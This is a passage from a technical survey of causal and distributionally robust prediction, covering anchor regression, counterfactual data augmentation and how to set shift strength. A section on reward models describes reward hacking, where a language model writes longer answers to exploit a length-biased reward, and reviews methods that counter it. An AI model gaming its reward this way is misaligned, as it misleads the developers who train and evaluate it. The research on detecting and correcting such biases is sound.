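On Colored MNIST, the selection diagram allows only the mechanism that assigns color to change. The estimated worst-case error was 95% for ordinary training, 90% for group DRO, 65% for invariant risk minimization and 25% for CRO, which is the minimum the label errors allow. In CRO's first generated dataset, green was almost perfectly correlated with one class, and the classifier trained on it relied on color. The next dataset reversed the colors, so only a classifier that used the digits' shapes could do well on both. Jalaldoust and colleagues point out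 that the comparison is uneven, because CRO was given a diagram showing that color could change and the other methods were not given this information.

### When only proxies for the changing variable are available

Sometimes the variable whose distribution changes is in the graph but not in the dataset. For example, socioeconomic status may affect a patient's present and later health, and its distribution differs between regions, but the records might hold only a rough questionnaire answer about it. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) study anchor regression in this situation in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*. They need to know only that the anchor $A$ has no causes in the graph and that the equations are linear.

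Let $A$ be a single variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $A'$ be a proxy equal to $A$ plus independent noise. With $A$ itself, anchor regression protects against interventions on $A$ of mean square up to $\gamma$. With $A'$ in its place and $\gamma>1$, the protection reaches only

$$1+(\gamma-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variance of $A'$ that comes from $A$. If half of the variance is noise, setting $\gamma=5$ protects up to 3. One could compensate by setting $\gamma=9$, but data with one proxy generally do not determine $\rho$. With several anchors there may be no right value of $\gamma$ at all, because the noise can shrink the set more in some directions than in others. The problem disappears only in the limit of unlimited interventions, since a predictor's error is uncorrelated with $A'$ exactly when it is uncorrelated with $A$.

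A second proxy $A''$ with its own independent noise solves the problem. For the prediction error $e_b$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[e_bA']\,\mathbb{E}[e_bA'']}{\mathbb{E}[A'A'']}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[e_bA]^2}{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}.$$

The noise in each proxy is independent of everything else in these products, so it averages out. The right side is the penalty that anchor regression would use if $A$ were in the data, so the original guarantee holds again. With several anchors, every direction in which they vary has to affect both proxies. If neither proxy responds to income, the method protects against changes in income no better than least squares does.

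### What a wrong graph does to the guarantee

Omitting a real arrow from the graph, whether between variables or from an $S$ node, is a more serious error than adding an unnecessary one, because it can make the guarantee false. An unnecessary arrow enlarges the ambiguity set, so the guarantee still holds. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) describes this asymmetry for decision problems, and the example with two readings shows the effect of each error.

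Suppose only the first machine can change, but the analyst allows for unlimited changes in both. The best predictor for that set is $(1,0,0)$, with a risk of 1, although $(1/2,0,1/2)$ would have guaranteed a risk of 0.5. Now suppose both machines can change, but the analyst allows for changes only in the first. The analyst uses $(1/2,0,1/2)$ and expects the risk to always be 0.5, but, as calculated earlier, a shift of strength $m$ in the second machine adds $m/4$ to the risk. At $m=4$ the risk is 1.5, which is worse than the causal predictor's risk of 1.

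A reversed arrow is an even worse error, because the assumed graph then doesn't contain the true one. Suppose there is a single reading, and the analyst believes that exposure affects the reading and that both affect severity. This graph fits the training data perfectly. It implies that $P(Y\mid X_1,X_2)$ is the mechanism of the disease, so the analyst keeps least squares and expects a risk of 0.5 under any change in the laboratory. The actual risk is $(2+m)/4$, which has no upper limit.

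Adding arrows whenever in doubt is therefore safe, but the bounds can become too wide to use. On Colored MNIST, ordinary training makes errors on roughly an eighth of the training images, and its bound is 95%. The gap is so large because a selection diagram lists the mechanisms that may change and puts no limit on how much. (Even with a limit, in linear models the training environments may only partly determine the worst-case risk.)

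*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) adds such a limit. The user states that a coefficient will change by $\delta$, give or take $\eta$, and the method returns an interval for the quantity of interest in the target environment. On a benchmark where the coefficient changed by 0.5, half of the interval's width is $2|\delta|+3\eta$. Overstating the change widened the interval, which still contained the true value. Stating a small, incorrect change was more dangerous because it produced a narrow interval that could miss the true value.

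All these methods also need variables that someone can name and measure. Jalaldoust and colleagues concede that drawing a causal graph for images or text is difficult. Colored MNIST is manageable because color is a single known variable. In the experiment with faces, Thams and colleagues could change how often older women are bald, but not what a bald older woman looks like in a photograph.

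## Approximating the set with counterfactual data

For images and text, it is often easier to produce examples of a change than to draw a causal graph. Someone who can't write an equation for how a doctor's style affects a clinical note can still rewrite the note in another doctor's style. Counterfactual data augmentation trains on such rewritten examples:

1. Choose an attribute whose relation to the target may change, such as writing style.
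2. Copy training examples, changing only that attribute.
3. Give each copy the label of its original.
4. Train on the originals and the copies together.

If the edits are accurate, the copies are samples from distributions that an intervention on the attribute would produce, so they approximate the ambiguity set. The procedure needs no equations, but it still relies on causal assumptions. Step 1 assumes that the mechanism behind the attribute may change, and step 3 assumes that changing the attribute does not affect the target.

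### What training on the copies optimizes

In the running example, the attribute is the laboratory reading $X_2$. Suppose we add fresh noise of variance $t$ to the reading in every row. The average squared error on the new data is

$$R_0(b)+t\,b_2^2,$$

which is the worst-case risk for shifts of strength up to $t$. Ordinary least squares on noisy copies therefore gives the best predictor for $M=t$.

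A more drastic edit replaces the reading with an independent random number of the same variance, 3. If a fraction $q$ of the rows keep their real reading, the covariances of $X_2$ with $X_1$ and $Y$ fall from 1 and 2 to $q$ and $2q$. Least squares then gives

$$b_2=\frac{q}{3-q^2},\qquad b_1=1-q\,b_2.$$

| Training data | Predictor | Risk with no shift | Risk at $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 1.50 |
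| Noise of variance 2 in every reading | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Originals and one random-reading copy of each | (0.91, 0.18) | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Originals and nine random-reading copies of each | (1.00, 0.03) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Random readings in every row | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on a mixture of originals and copies minimizes the average risk rather than the worst-case risk. With one random-reading copy per original, the predictor (0.91, 0.18) has risk 0.71 on the originals and 1.11 on the copies, for an average of 0.91. The causal predictor has risk 1 on both, so its worst-case risk is lower but its average is higher. Similarly, if half the rows have noise of variance 4 and the rest have none, training protects up to the average strength, 2, whereas group DRO with the two halves as groups would protect up to 4. The proportion of edited rows is in effect a guess at how often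 the intervention will happen.

Averaging is enough if the edited data already follow the worst distribution in the set, which is why random readings in every row give the causal predictor. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used the same technique in their proof.

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) gives the corresponding result for classification. In its main example, the label is a patient's condition, the attribute is the caregiver who wrote the note, and only the relation between the two may change. If the data include every note in every caregiver's style, style and condition are independent. The paper shows that the best classifier for this balanced data has the smallest worst-case error rate over all possible relations between condition and caregiver, provided that the medically relevant content can be recovered from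 the text. With only two styles, adding one copy of each note in the other style balances the data exactly, but a continuous attribute such as the laboratory reading needs many copies.

### Penalizing differences between copies

Pooling originals and copies discards the information about which rows belong together. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) use this information in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*. They group images that share a label and show the same object, and add to the training loss a penalty proportional to the variance of the prediction within each group.

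In the running example, give each patient many copies whose readings contain independent noise of variance $t$. Predictions for the same patient then have variance $t\,b_2^2$. Adding $\lambda$ times this variance to the average error on the copies gives

$$R_0(b)+(1+\lambda)\,t\,b_2^2.$$

This protects up to strength $(1+\lambda)t$. With $t=0.5$ and $\lambda=7$, the bound is 4, although the average strength in the copies is 0.5. So small edits are enough, just as small differences between environments were enough for extrapolation.

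Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's ambiguity set contains shifts in "style" features, such as brightness or posture, measured against how much those features vary in training. In effect, this is a Wasserstein ball with infinite transport costs on everything except style. They prove that, for logistic regression on images that depend linearly on style, ordinary training has infinite worst-case loss under unlimited style shifts, while an infinitely strong penalty achieves the lowest possible worst-case loss as the data grow. They also prove that, for general losses and small shifts, the worst-case loss is approximately the training loss plus $\sqrt{\xi}$ times the standard deviation of the loss within groups, where $\xi$ is the size of the set.

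In one experiment, they trained a network on 20,000 photographs to detect eyeglasses. In the training set, photographs of people with glasses had lower image quality. With ordinary training, the network had an error rate of 2% on test photographs where this was still true and 65% where the relation was reversed. Adding 5,000 copies that differed only in image quality made no noticeable difference with ordinary training, but applying the penalty to the same copies reduced the error on the reversed test set to 13%.

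Pooling failed here because every copy was a low-quality image of a person with glasses, so quality still predicted glasses. Pooling would have done better with copies that broke this association. The experiment does show that the penalty has a weaker requirement than pooling, since the copies only have to vary in quality, not balance the data. When the groups instead contained different photographs of the same person, the error on the reversed test set was 28%, probably because such photographs differ in much more than quality. In another experiment, the task was to classify stick figures as children or adults, and movement was the misleading feature. A penalty on just 50 pairs reduced the error from 41% to 9% when the relation between movement and age was reversed.

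### Without copies, the direction of causation matters

Some attributes are hard to edit, which makes it hard to create counterfactual copies of examples. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor counterfactually invariant to an attribute $Z$ if its output would be the same whatever value $Z$ had taken. Checking this directly requires such copies, so the paper derives conditions that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. Which condition applies depends on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features.

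Suppose the label causes the features, as when a reviewer's rating of a film determines the text of the review. Let $Z$ be the film's genre, and suppose that fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings. A predictor that uses only the sentiment will then correctly give romantic comedies higher scores on average. Requiring its predictions to be independent of genre would force it to discard information about the rating. The predictions should instead be independent of genre given the label, meaning that among films with the same rating, they have the same distribution in every genre.

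In other problems the features cause the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. Book reviews may be more positive and book buyers more generous with votes, so the type of product is a common cause that links sentiment $Z$ to helpfulness. A predictor that uses only parts of the text unaffected by sentiment should then be independent of $Z$ overall, but need not be independent of it given the votes. If a badly written review received many votes, the voters were likely generous, and generous voters are more common where sentiment is positive. If the link comes from how the data were selected rather than from a common cause, the requirement changes back to independence given the label, provided the link is what they call purely spurious.

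Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. For both directions of causation, the penalty that matched the direction gave the best accuracy when the relation between sentiment and label changed. Without a penalty, the classifier that predicted helpfulness did worse than chance after a large change in that relation. When the label was the product category, which influences the text, the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

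Satisfying the condition does not guarantee invariance to individual edits, since it concerns only distributions. The best invariant predictor is also not always worst-case optimal, because it cannot use the parts of a text affected by $Z$, and some of these may help predict the label in every distribution. Veitch and colleagues prove that the two optima coincide if the affected parts add no information about the label once $Z$ and the unaffected parts are known, and if further conditions hold on the causal structure and on which combinations of $Z$ and label occur.

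### Edits that flip the label

An editor can also change the label and its causes and leave everything else unchanged. In the running example, this means putting another patient's exposure and severity next to the original reading. The new row has the same distribution as one in which we replaced the reading, so it breaks the same relation. This way, no one has to name the unstable features, because everything the editor leaves unchanged loses its relation to the label.

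In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to edit about 2,400 film reviews so that positive ones became negative and vice versa. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The table gives accuracies for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM) that used only word frequencies.

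| Training reviews | SVM, original reviews | SVM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The SVM trained on original reviews was no better than guessing on edited ones. It had relied on words such as "romantic" and "horror", which are associated with good and bad reviews respectively, but the workers had no reason to change them. Training on both original and edited reviews removed this reliance and lowered accuracy on the originals by one or two percentage points. Testing on edited reviews favors a model trained on edits by the same workers, so results on unedited text from elsewhere are more informative. On Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter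 posts, five types of model trained on the mixture beat the same models trained on the same number of original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

Later results were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested the approach on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

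Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why counterfactual edits can fail to help. If an editor flips a label by changing "eating" to "drinking", the other words in the sentence appear with both labels. A model trained on many such pairs learns to rely on verbs and ignore the number of children in the sentence, although changing "two" to "three" would also have flipped the label. They prove in a linear model that training with the edits can be worse than training without them if the editors change too few of the features that robustly predict the label.

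The second reading $X_3$ from the running example behaves the same way. Suppose its machine will never change, but the editors replace only exposure and severity. Both readings then lose their relation to $Y$. If the editors change every row, the result is the needlessly conservative predictor $(1,0,0)$, which an analyst would also get by wrongly allowing for changes in both machines.

To test the explanation, Joshi and He sorted edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edits of a single type. When trained on edits that only inserted words, the model reached 79.3% accuracy on new edits of that type, compared with 74.9% when trained on the same amount of unedited data. On edits that changed a negation, the same two models reached 55.0% and 69.3%. Using more types of edit with the same amount of data improved accuracy on a different dataset. Even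 with all the types, RoBERTa reached only 70.0% on that dataset when trained on edited data, compared with 73.8% when trained on unedited data. For BERT, the figures were 60.2% and 59.7%. A stronger pretrained model may already have learned most of what the edits teach. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls the narrow focus on edited features "myopia" and reports gains of 1.0% to 5.9% from two constraints designed to counter it.

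### Copies written by language models

Human editing is slow, and the workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study needed about five minutes per review. Language models can write counterfactual copies quickly, but they don't distinguish differences in style between two authors from differences that come from the subject.

Feder and colleagues give the example of a caregiver who mostly treats patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A language model asked to imitate this caregiver may add invented blood pressure values to another patient's note. To avoid this, they match patients with similar medications, laboratory results and earlier caregivers, and attribute the remaining differences between notes to the caregivers who wrote them. In one version, they give a language model matched notes and ask it to rewrite a note in their style. In another, they use numerical representations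 of the notes. They calculate the change between an earlier note and the discharge summary for a matched patient with a different final caregiver, then add this change to the representation of the original patient's earlier note.

They trained classifiers on one collection of hospital notes and tested them on another. For extracting medical conditions, the second version improved precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8, outperforming reweighting, group DRO and invariant risk minimization. In another experiment, on restaurant reviews, they sampled the training data so that mentioning food correlated with the rating, then tested on data without this correlation.

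| Method | Accuracy, no artificial correlation | Accuracy after the correlation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Extra examples from a language model, without matching | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Matched rewrites | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The language model alone made things worse, so the improvement came from the causal assumptions that guided it. Accurate copies also have an advantage over reweighting when attribute and label almost always occur together, because reweighting then depends on the few rows where they don't, while copies supply the missing combinations. In simulations, Feder and colleagues corrupted the edits so that they only partly changed the attribute. Accuracy fell, particularly when the correlation was strong, but reweighting became preferable only when the corruption was severe.

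Recent work also uses language models to choose the attribute. In *UNMASK* (2026), one model reads unlabeled training texts and proposes surface patterns that the task shouldn't depend on, along with a short program to test for each one. A different model writes the edits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) starts from word pairs that are strongly associated with one label, has language models write examples in which those pairs occur with a different label, and uses several models to check the results.

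### Causal edits for reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers, each marked with the one people preferred, and then train the language model to get high scores. If people tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The language model will then write longer answers even when they are no better, which is a form of reward hacking.

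Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train reward models on two kinds of artificial answer pairs. For the first, a language model lists qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of them. They label the better version as preferred. For the second, they pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them as tied. Neither answer addresses the question, so differences in unstable attributes such as length or formatting shouldn't affect the score, and no one has to list those attributes.

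On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer, a version of the method based on Gemma-2-9B scored 87.8%. Ordinary training scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, scored 82.5%. The gains were largest for safety and reasoning. With another base model, the method did worse than RRM on the hardest chat questions. It was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of changes that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing. But these changes still reduced its accuracy by about 20% in relative terms, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of the sensitivity remained.

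The tied pairs are needed because an edit that improves an answer's clarity may also change its length, and a preference for the clearer version then teaches the reward model to favor both changes. In the ablations, adding any kind of tied pair worked better than training with quality edits alone. Ties with unrelated questions may not remove the length bias, however, because a reward model could learn to favor length only among relevant answers.

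Other methods target known biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) rewrites the rejected answer to include a suspected cue, such as a confident tone, and retrains the reward model to still prefer the other answer. In these pairs the cue signals a worse answer instead of being irrelevant, so too many of them could teach the model to penalize the cue. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses ties selected by their estimated effect on the model's reliance on spurious features. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids edits because it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into an equivalent one of length 50. It instead penalizes violations of an independence condition in the style of Veitch and colleagues.

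### Recognizing bad edits

Edits can also do harm by changing a true cause of the label. Suppose every copy has a random reading, but the editing process also adds noise of variance 1 to exposure while keeping the label. Least squares on the copies gives $(1/2,0)$, with a risk of 1.25 whatever the machine does. The sign of this problem is worse performance even on data where nothing has shifted. The unmatched examples in the restaurant experiment fit this description, since accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.80 without any artificial correlation. Srivastava and colleagues warn that paraphrasing, too, can inadvertently change the qualities that matter. Having people label a sample of copies without seeing the originals would reveal such changes, because their labels would disagree with the inherited ones.

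Counterfactual edits can cover too few attributes. If both laboratory machines may change but we randomize only $X_2$, part of the weight on $X_2$ moves to $X_3$, as it did under extrapolation. A test that varies only $X_2$ would not reveal this problem.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when a reward's bias toward length was corrected with a penalty instead of edits. The language model's answers became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared in training without the penalty. The paper also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out replacing one bias with another. Detecting such a substitution requires training a language model on the corrected reward, then measuring attributes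 of its answers that the correction did not target.

If editing leaves traces, a predictor can recognize the copies and treat them differently. With one random-reading copy per original, it could use $(1/2,1/2)$ on the originals and $(1,0)$ on the copies, for an average risk of 0.75 instead of 0.91. Records from the next hospital contain no traces of editing, so the predictor would use $(1/2,1/2)$ on all of them and have no protection.

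Kaushik and colleagues checked for traces of editing by training classifiers to separate edited from original text. BERT classified 77.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On sentence pairs, it did little better than always choosing the larger class. The improvements on unedited reviews from other websites suggest that the sentiment models did not rely entirely on these traces.

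Traces do more harm if they also predict the label. Joshi and He found that workers often created contradictions by adding a negation. This strengthened an association already present in the data, and accuracy on a test designed to expose it fell from 57.5% to 49.6%. In RewardExplainer's pairs, the rewritten answer is always the rejected one, so a reward model could reduce its loss by penalizing signs of rewriting. Srivastava and colleagues' quality edits include both improved and degraded answers, so rewritten text appears among both the preferred and the rejected answers. Another precaution is to rewrite the originals too, without changing the attribute, so that traces no longer distinguish them from the copies.

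## Setting the strength of the shifts

In every construction so far, the user must choose a number: the radius of a ball, $\gamma$ in DRIG, $k$ in minimax REx, or the amount of noise in edited copies. Many published rules for choosing a radius solve a different problem from setting the strength of the shifts.

### A radius for sampling error and a radius for change

A Wasserstein ball around a sample can guard against sampling error. The ball then only has to contain the distribution that produced the sample, and its radius can shrink to zero as the sample grows. A ball can also guard against a real difference between the old hospital and the next one, and more data from the old hospital does not reduce that difference.

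Most of the statistical theory concerns sampling error. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews this theory and gives a standard radius of order $n^{-1/\max\{2,d\}}$ for $n$ samples of $d$ variables. The running example has three variables, so a thousand times as many patients would cut the radius to a tenth. For linear and other structured models the rate improves to $n^{-1/2}$, and Ehyaei and colleagues show that knowing the structural equations also makes the rate independent of the number of variables. The radius in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) likewise shrinks to zero as calibration data accumulate. Li and colleagues point out that a vanishing radius makes DRO a tool against overfitting.

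A constant offset of 1.41 in every laboratory reading puts the new hospital at a Wasserstein distance of 1.41 from the old one, however many patients either has. A radius set by sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows, so with a very large dataset the fit is close to least squares and has almost no protection against the offset.

Li and colleagues bound the excess loss in the target environment for a radius $r$ that does not vanish. One term is proportional to the distance between the target distribution and the nearest point of the ball, and is zero when the ball contains the target. Another is the extra worst-case loss that the ball adds to the best decision for the training distribution, and it grows with $r$. The bound shows this trade-off, but evaluating it requires knowing how far away the target is.

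### The price of a wrong strength

For the running example, the table gives the exact risk of the best predictor for each bound $M$ when the laboratory shift actually has strength $m$.

| Predictor | $m=0$ | $m=2$ | $m=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for $M=0$ (least squares) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Best for $M=2$ | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Best for $M=10$ | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Causal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

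Subtracting the lowest achievable risk at strength $m$ gives the regret from having chosen $M$:

$$\frac{(m-M)^2}{(2+m)(2+M)^2}.$$

Compared with choosing $M = m$, choosing $M = 0$ when $m = 10$ adds 2.08 to the risk, while choosing $M = 10$ when $m = 0$ adds 0.35. For a fixed $M$, the added risk from underestimating $m$ grows without limit as $m$ grows, but overestimating never adds more than 0.5. So it is better to overestimate $m$, provided the machine is what changes. If the disease changes instead, a larger $M$ only raises the risk.

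Even if we err upward, the largest conceivable value of $m$ can be too large a choice for $M$. Suppose we know only that $m$ lies between 0 and 10. Regret is largest at one end of this range. Choosing $M$ so that the regret is the same at both ends gives $M\approx2.9$, and the regret then never exceeds 0.18. With $M=10$ it can reach 0.35.

If we know roughly how shift strengths vary across hospitals, we don't have to optimize for the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes quantile risk minimization, which trains a predictor to perform well with probability $\alpha$ over environments. Risk in the example rises with $m$, so this means setting $M$ to the $\alpha$-quantile of the strengths. If 90% of hospitals have a shift of at most 4, the predictor for $M=4$ achieves the lowest upper bound on risk that holds for 90% of hospitals.

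One can also choose a tolerable loss instead of a strength. Li and colleagues study an alternative to DRO called robust satisficing, which fixes a level of loss $\tau$ and makes any excess over $\tau$ grow as slowly as possible with distance from the training data. If we measure distance by shift strength, the running example becomes minimizing $b_2^2$ subject to a training risk of at most $\tau$. A hospital that accepts a training risk of 0.625, a quarter more than the minimum, gets $(3/4,1/4)$, the predictor for $M=2$. People may find it easier to say how much accuracy they would give up than how badly a future machine will behave. Li and colleagues find that satisficing can beat DRO when the direction of the shift is known but its size is badly underestimated, and that DRO does better when only the size is known.

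### Domain knowledge and held-out hospitals

When there are no test data, Shen and colleagues leave the choice of $\gamma$ to domain expertise. For the laboratory, one could base it on quality-control limits. If inspectors reject any machine with an offset above 1.5 or extra noise with a standard deviation above 0.5, then $m\le1.5^2+0.5^2=2.5$.

This still has to be converted into $\gamma$, which multiplies the differences seen in training. With one unshifted hospital and one whose machine adds noise of variance 1, equally weighted, DRIG protects against noise of variance up to $\gamma/2$, so the right setting is 5. If the second machine had added noise of variance 4, the same $\gamma$ would protect against variance up to 10. A value of $\gamma$ from another study is therefore of little use unless the training environments in the two studies differ by similar amounts.

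Ordinary regularization complicates the conversion further. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) applied linear anchor regression and a boosted-tree version to data from 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases. In the linear version, making the ordinary penalty on the coefficients ten times larger lowered the best $\gamma$ about tenfold. They know of no explanation for this and consider it a problem for choosing $\gamma$ from prior knowledge.

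The usual alternative is to hold out one environment at a time and keep the $\gamma$ that gives the best predictions there on average. In the intensive-care study this typically gave a value between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues judge that reasonable for the six broadly similar databases used for training, but too small for the three they had set aside as truly different, one of them from a children's hospital. A well-chosen $\gamma$ reduced the squared error in predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, by about 1% on several databases and about 3% on the children's hospital database. These gains are small, but for some databases, matching them with a locally trained model took about twice as many local patients.

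The running example shows why holding out hospitals leads to small values of the bound $M$. Suppose three hospitals have strengths 0, 1 and 2, and each fit targets $M$ directly. The average held-out risk is the risk at the average strength, so minimizing it selects $M=1$. Minimizing the worst held-out risk would select $M=2$, but in real data a noisy hospital can distort this choice, just as it can distort group DRO. If the next hospital has $m=10$, the risk is 1.67 with $M=1$, 1.25 with $M=2$, and 1 with the causal predictor.

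The exact value of $\gamma$ may matter less than this suggests. Shen and colleagues trained DRIG to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, using 11,485 unmodified cells and ten environments in which an experiment had altered one of these ten genes. They tested it on 50 environments in which the altered gene was not among the ten. The worst-case error fell as $\gamma$ rose and was fairly stable above 5. Similarly, in the running example, raising $M$ from 10 to infinity moves the weight $b_2$ only from 0.08 to 0. However, the 50 test environments were the ones where least squares on unmodified cells did worst, a selection that favors large values of $\gamma$, and Sola and colleagues conclude from their single-cell data that bounding the strength is crucial. In any case, plotting the whole range of predictors takes little computation, and Berarducci and colleagues have a closed formula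 for theirs.

With only one training hospital, there are no differences between hospitals for $\gamma$ to multiply. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) creates artificial environments by reweighting patients according to their predicted values, and penalizes predictors whose squared error varies with the prediction. The weight of this penalty replaces $\gamma$. The penalty has no effect on normally distributed data, such as the running example's, because the error of least squares is independent of its prediction and the penalty is already zero. In the paper's experiments on single-cell data, combining the penalty with DRIG gave the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

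### Data from the target hospital

Records from the new hospital can make much of this guessing unnecessary, even before any outcomes are known. Shen and colleagues' example is predicting heart rate 48 hours after admission, where a hospital has the features of many patients but few outcomes. Their method DRIG-A chooses a nonnegative weight $\tilde\omega_e$ for each training environment so that

$$G_0+\sum_e\tilde\omega_e(G_e-G_0)$$

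comes as close as possible to the second-moment matrix of the target data. Here $G_e$ is the second-moment matrix of features and outcome in environment $e$, and 0 is the reference environment. The sum of the weights gives $\gamma$, and their proportions say how much each environment counts. If the target has no labeled patients, the method matches only the part of the matrix that concerns the features.

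In the running example, the mean square of the readings is 3 at the first hospital and 4 at the second. If it is 5 at the new hospital, DRIG-A gives the second hospital a weight of 2, which yields $(3/4,1/4)$, the best predictor for $m=2$.

But a shift of strength 2 in the disease would also raise the mean square of the readings to 5 and leave every other moment of the features unchanged. In that case $(3/4,1/4)$ has a risk of 1.75, compared with 1 for least squares and 0.75 for the best predictor. We could distinguish the two cases using outcomes, since the mean square of $Y$ is 2 if the machine changed and 4 if the disease did. With normally distributed data and 50 labeled patients, the standard error of the estimated mean square is 0.4 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

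DRIG-A has one adjustable number per environment, which is often too few to match the target's moments. DRIG-A+ replaces $\gamma$ with a matrix for the features and a single number for the outcome, so it can change the shape of the ambiguity set as well as its size. It fits the matrix to the plentiful unlabeled data and uses the labeled data only for the single number. Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, DRIG-A+ has a lower expected error than least squares fitted to the labeled target data if there are enough unlabeled patients and few enough labeled ones. In the single-cell data, both methods outperformed those that used only training data, and their advantage over least squares on the target shrank as the number of labels grew. Because of this added flexibility, however, DRIG-A+ generally no longer recovers the causal coefficients, even when the training data identify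 them.

Neither method can match a change in the disease if only the machine varied in training, because both rescale observed differences. Labeled patients can correct this if one uses them to refit the predictor. Londschien and colleagues minimize

$$\sum_{i\in\text{target}}(y_i-x_i^\top b)^2+\alpha\lVert b-b_{\text{source}}\rVert^2,$$

where $b_{\text{source}}$ comes from anchor regression on the other hospitals, and choose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ by cross-validation on the target patients. With very few local patients, it was best to use the external model unchanged. With more it was best to refit it, and with a large number it was best to ignore the external data. For the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients already matched the external one.

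### When training data do not determine the worst case

No choice of $\gamma$ protects against a change in the second laboratory machine if that machine was identical at every training hospital. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) ask how well any predictor can do in this case in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. In their model, environments add shifts to the features but don't change the mechanism that generates the outcome, and hidden variables may affect both the features and the outcome.

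The training data then determine the causal coefficients only along directions in which the features shifted. Along any other direction, many coefficients fit equally well. If the third feature $X_3$ never shifts, its correlation with the disease could mean that it causes the disease, that the disease causes it, or that they share a cause. These possibilities imply different outcomes when $X_3$ does shift. Kostin and colleagues therefore take a second worst case, over all models compatible with the training data:

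$$\sup_{\text{compatible models}}\ \sup_{\text{allowed shifts}}\ \mathbb{E}[(Y-b^\top X)^2].$$

To keep this finite, the user must supply a bound $C$ on the length of the causal coefficient vector. Write $\beta^S$ for the part of that vector that the data determine, and let $C_{\ker}=\sqrt{C^2-\lVert\beta^S\rVert^2}$ be the greatest possible length of the rest. Let the test shifts have second moments up to $\gamma M_{\text{seen}}$ in directions seen in training and up to $\gamma'$ in new directions, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. The double worst case is then

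$$R_0(b)+\gamma(\beta^S-b)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^S-b)+\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\lVert R^\top b\rVert\big)^2.$$

The first two terms are the risk that anchor regression or DRIG would minimize. The last term adds up the two ways a new shift can increase the error. Each unit of shift moves the prediction by up to $\lVert R^\top b\rVert$ and may move the outcome by up to $C_{\ker}$ in the opposite direction.

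If $\gamma'$ is large enough, the best predictor gives the new directions no weight at all. Let $T$ be a matrix whose columns span all the other directions, $\Sigma$ the second-moment matrix of the features in the reference environment and $c$ the vector of their mean products with $Y$ there. The solution is

$$b=\beta^S+T\big[T^\top(\gamma M_{\text{seen}}+\Sigma)T\big]^{-1}T^\top(c-\Sigma\beta^S).$$

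In other words, one drops the new directions and applies the usual method to what is left.

Take the three-feature example, with shifts in $X_2$ up to strength 2 and new shifts in $X_3$ up to $\gamma'$. The true coefficients are $(1,0,0)$, so $C=1$ is the smallest valid bound. Nothing in the data determines the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_3$, so $C_{\ker}=1$ as well. Minimizing the double worst case gives

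$$b_3=\frac{3-4\gamma'}{7+4\gamma'}\ \text{ for }\gamma'<\tfrac34,\qquad b_3=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

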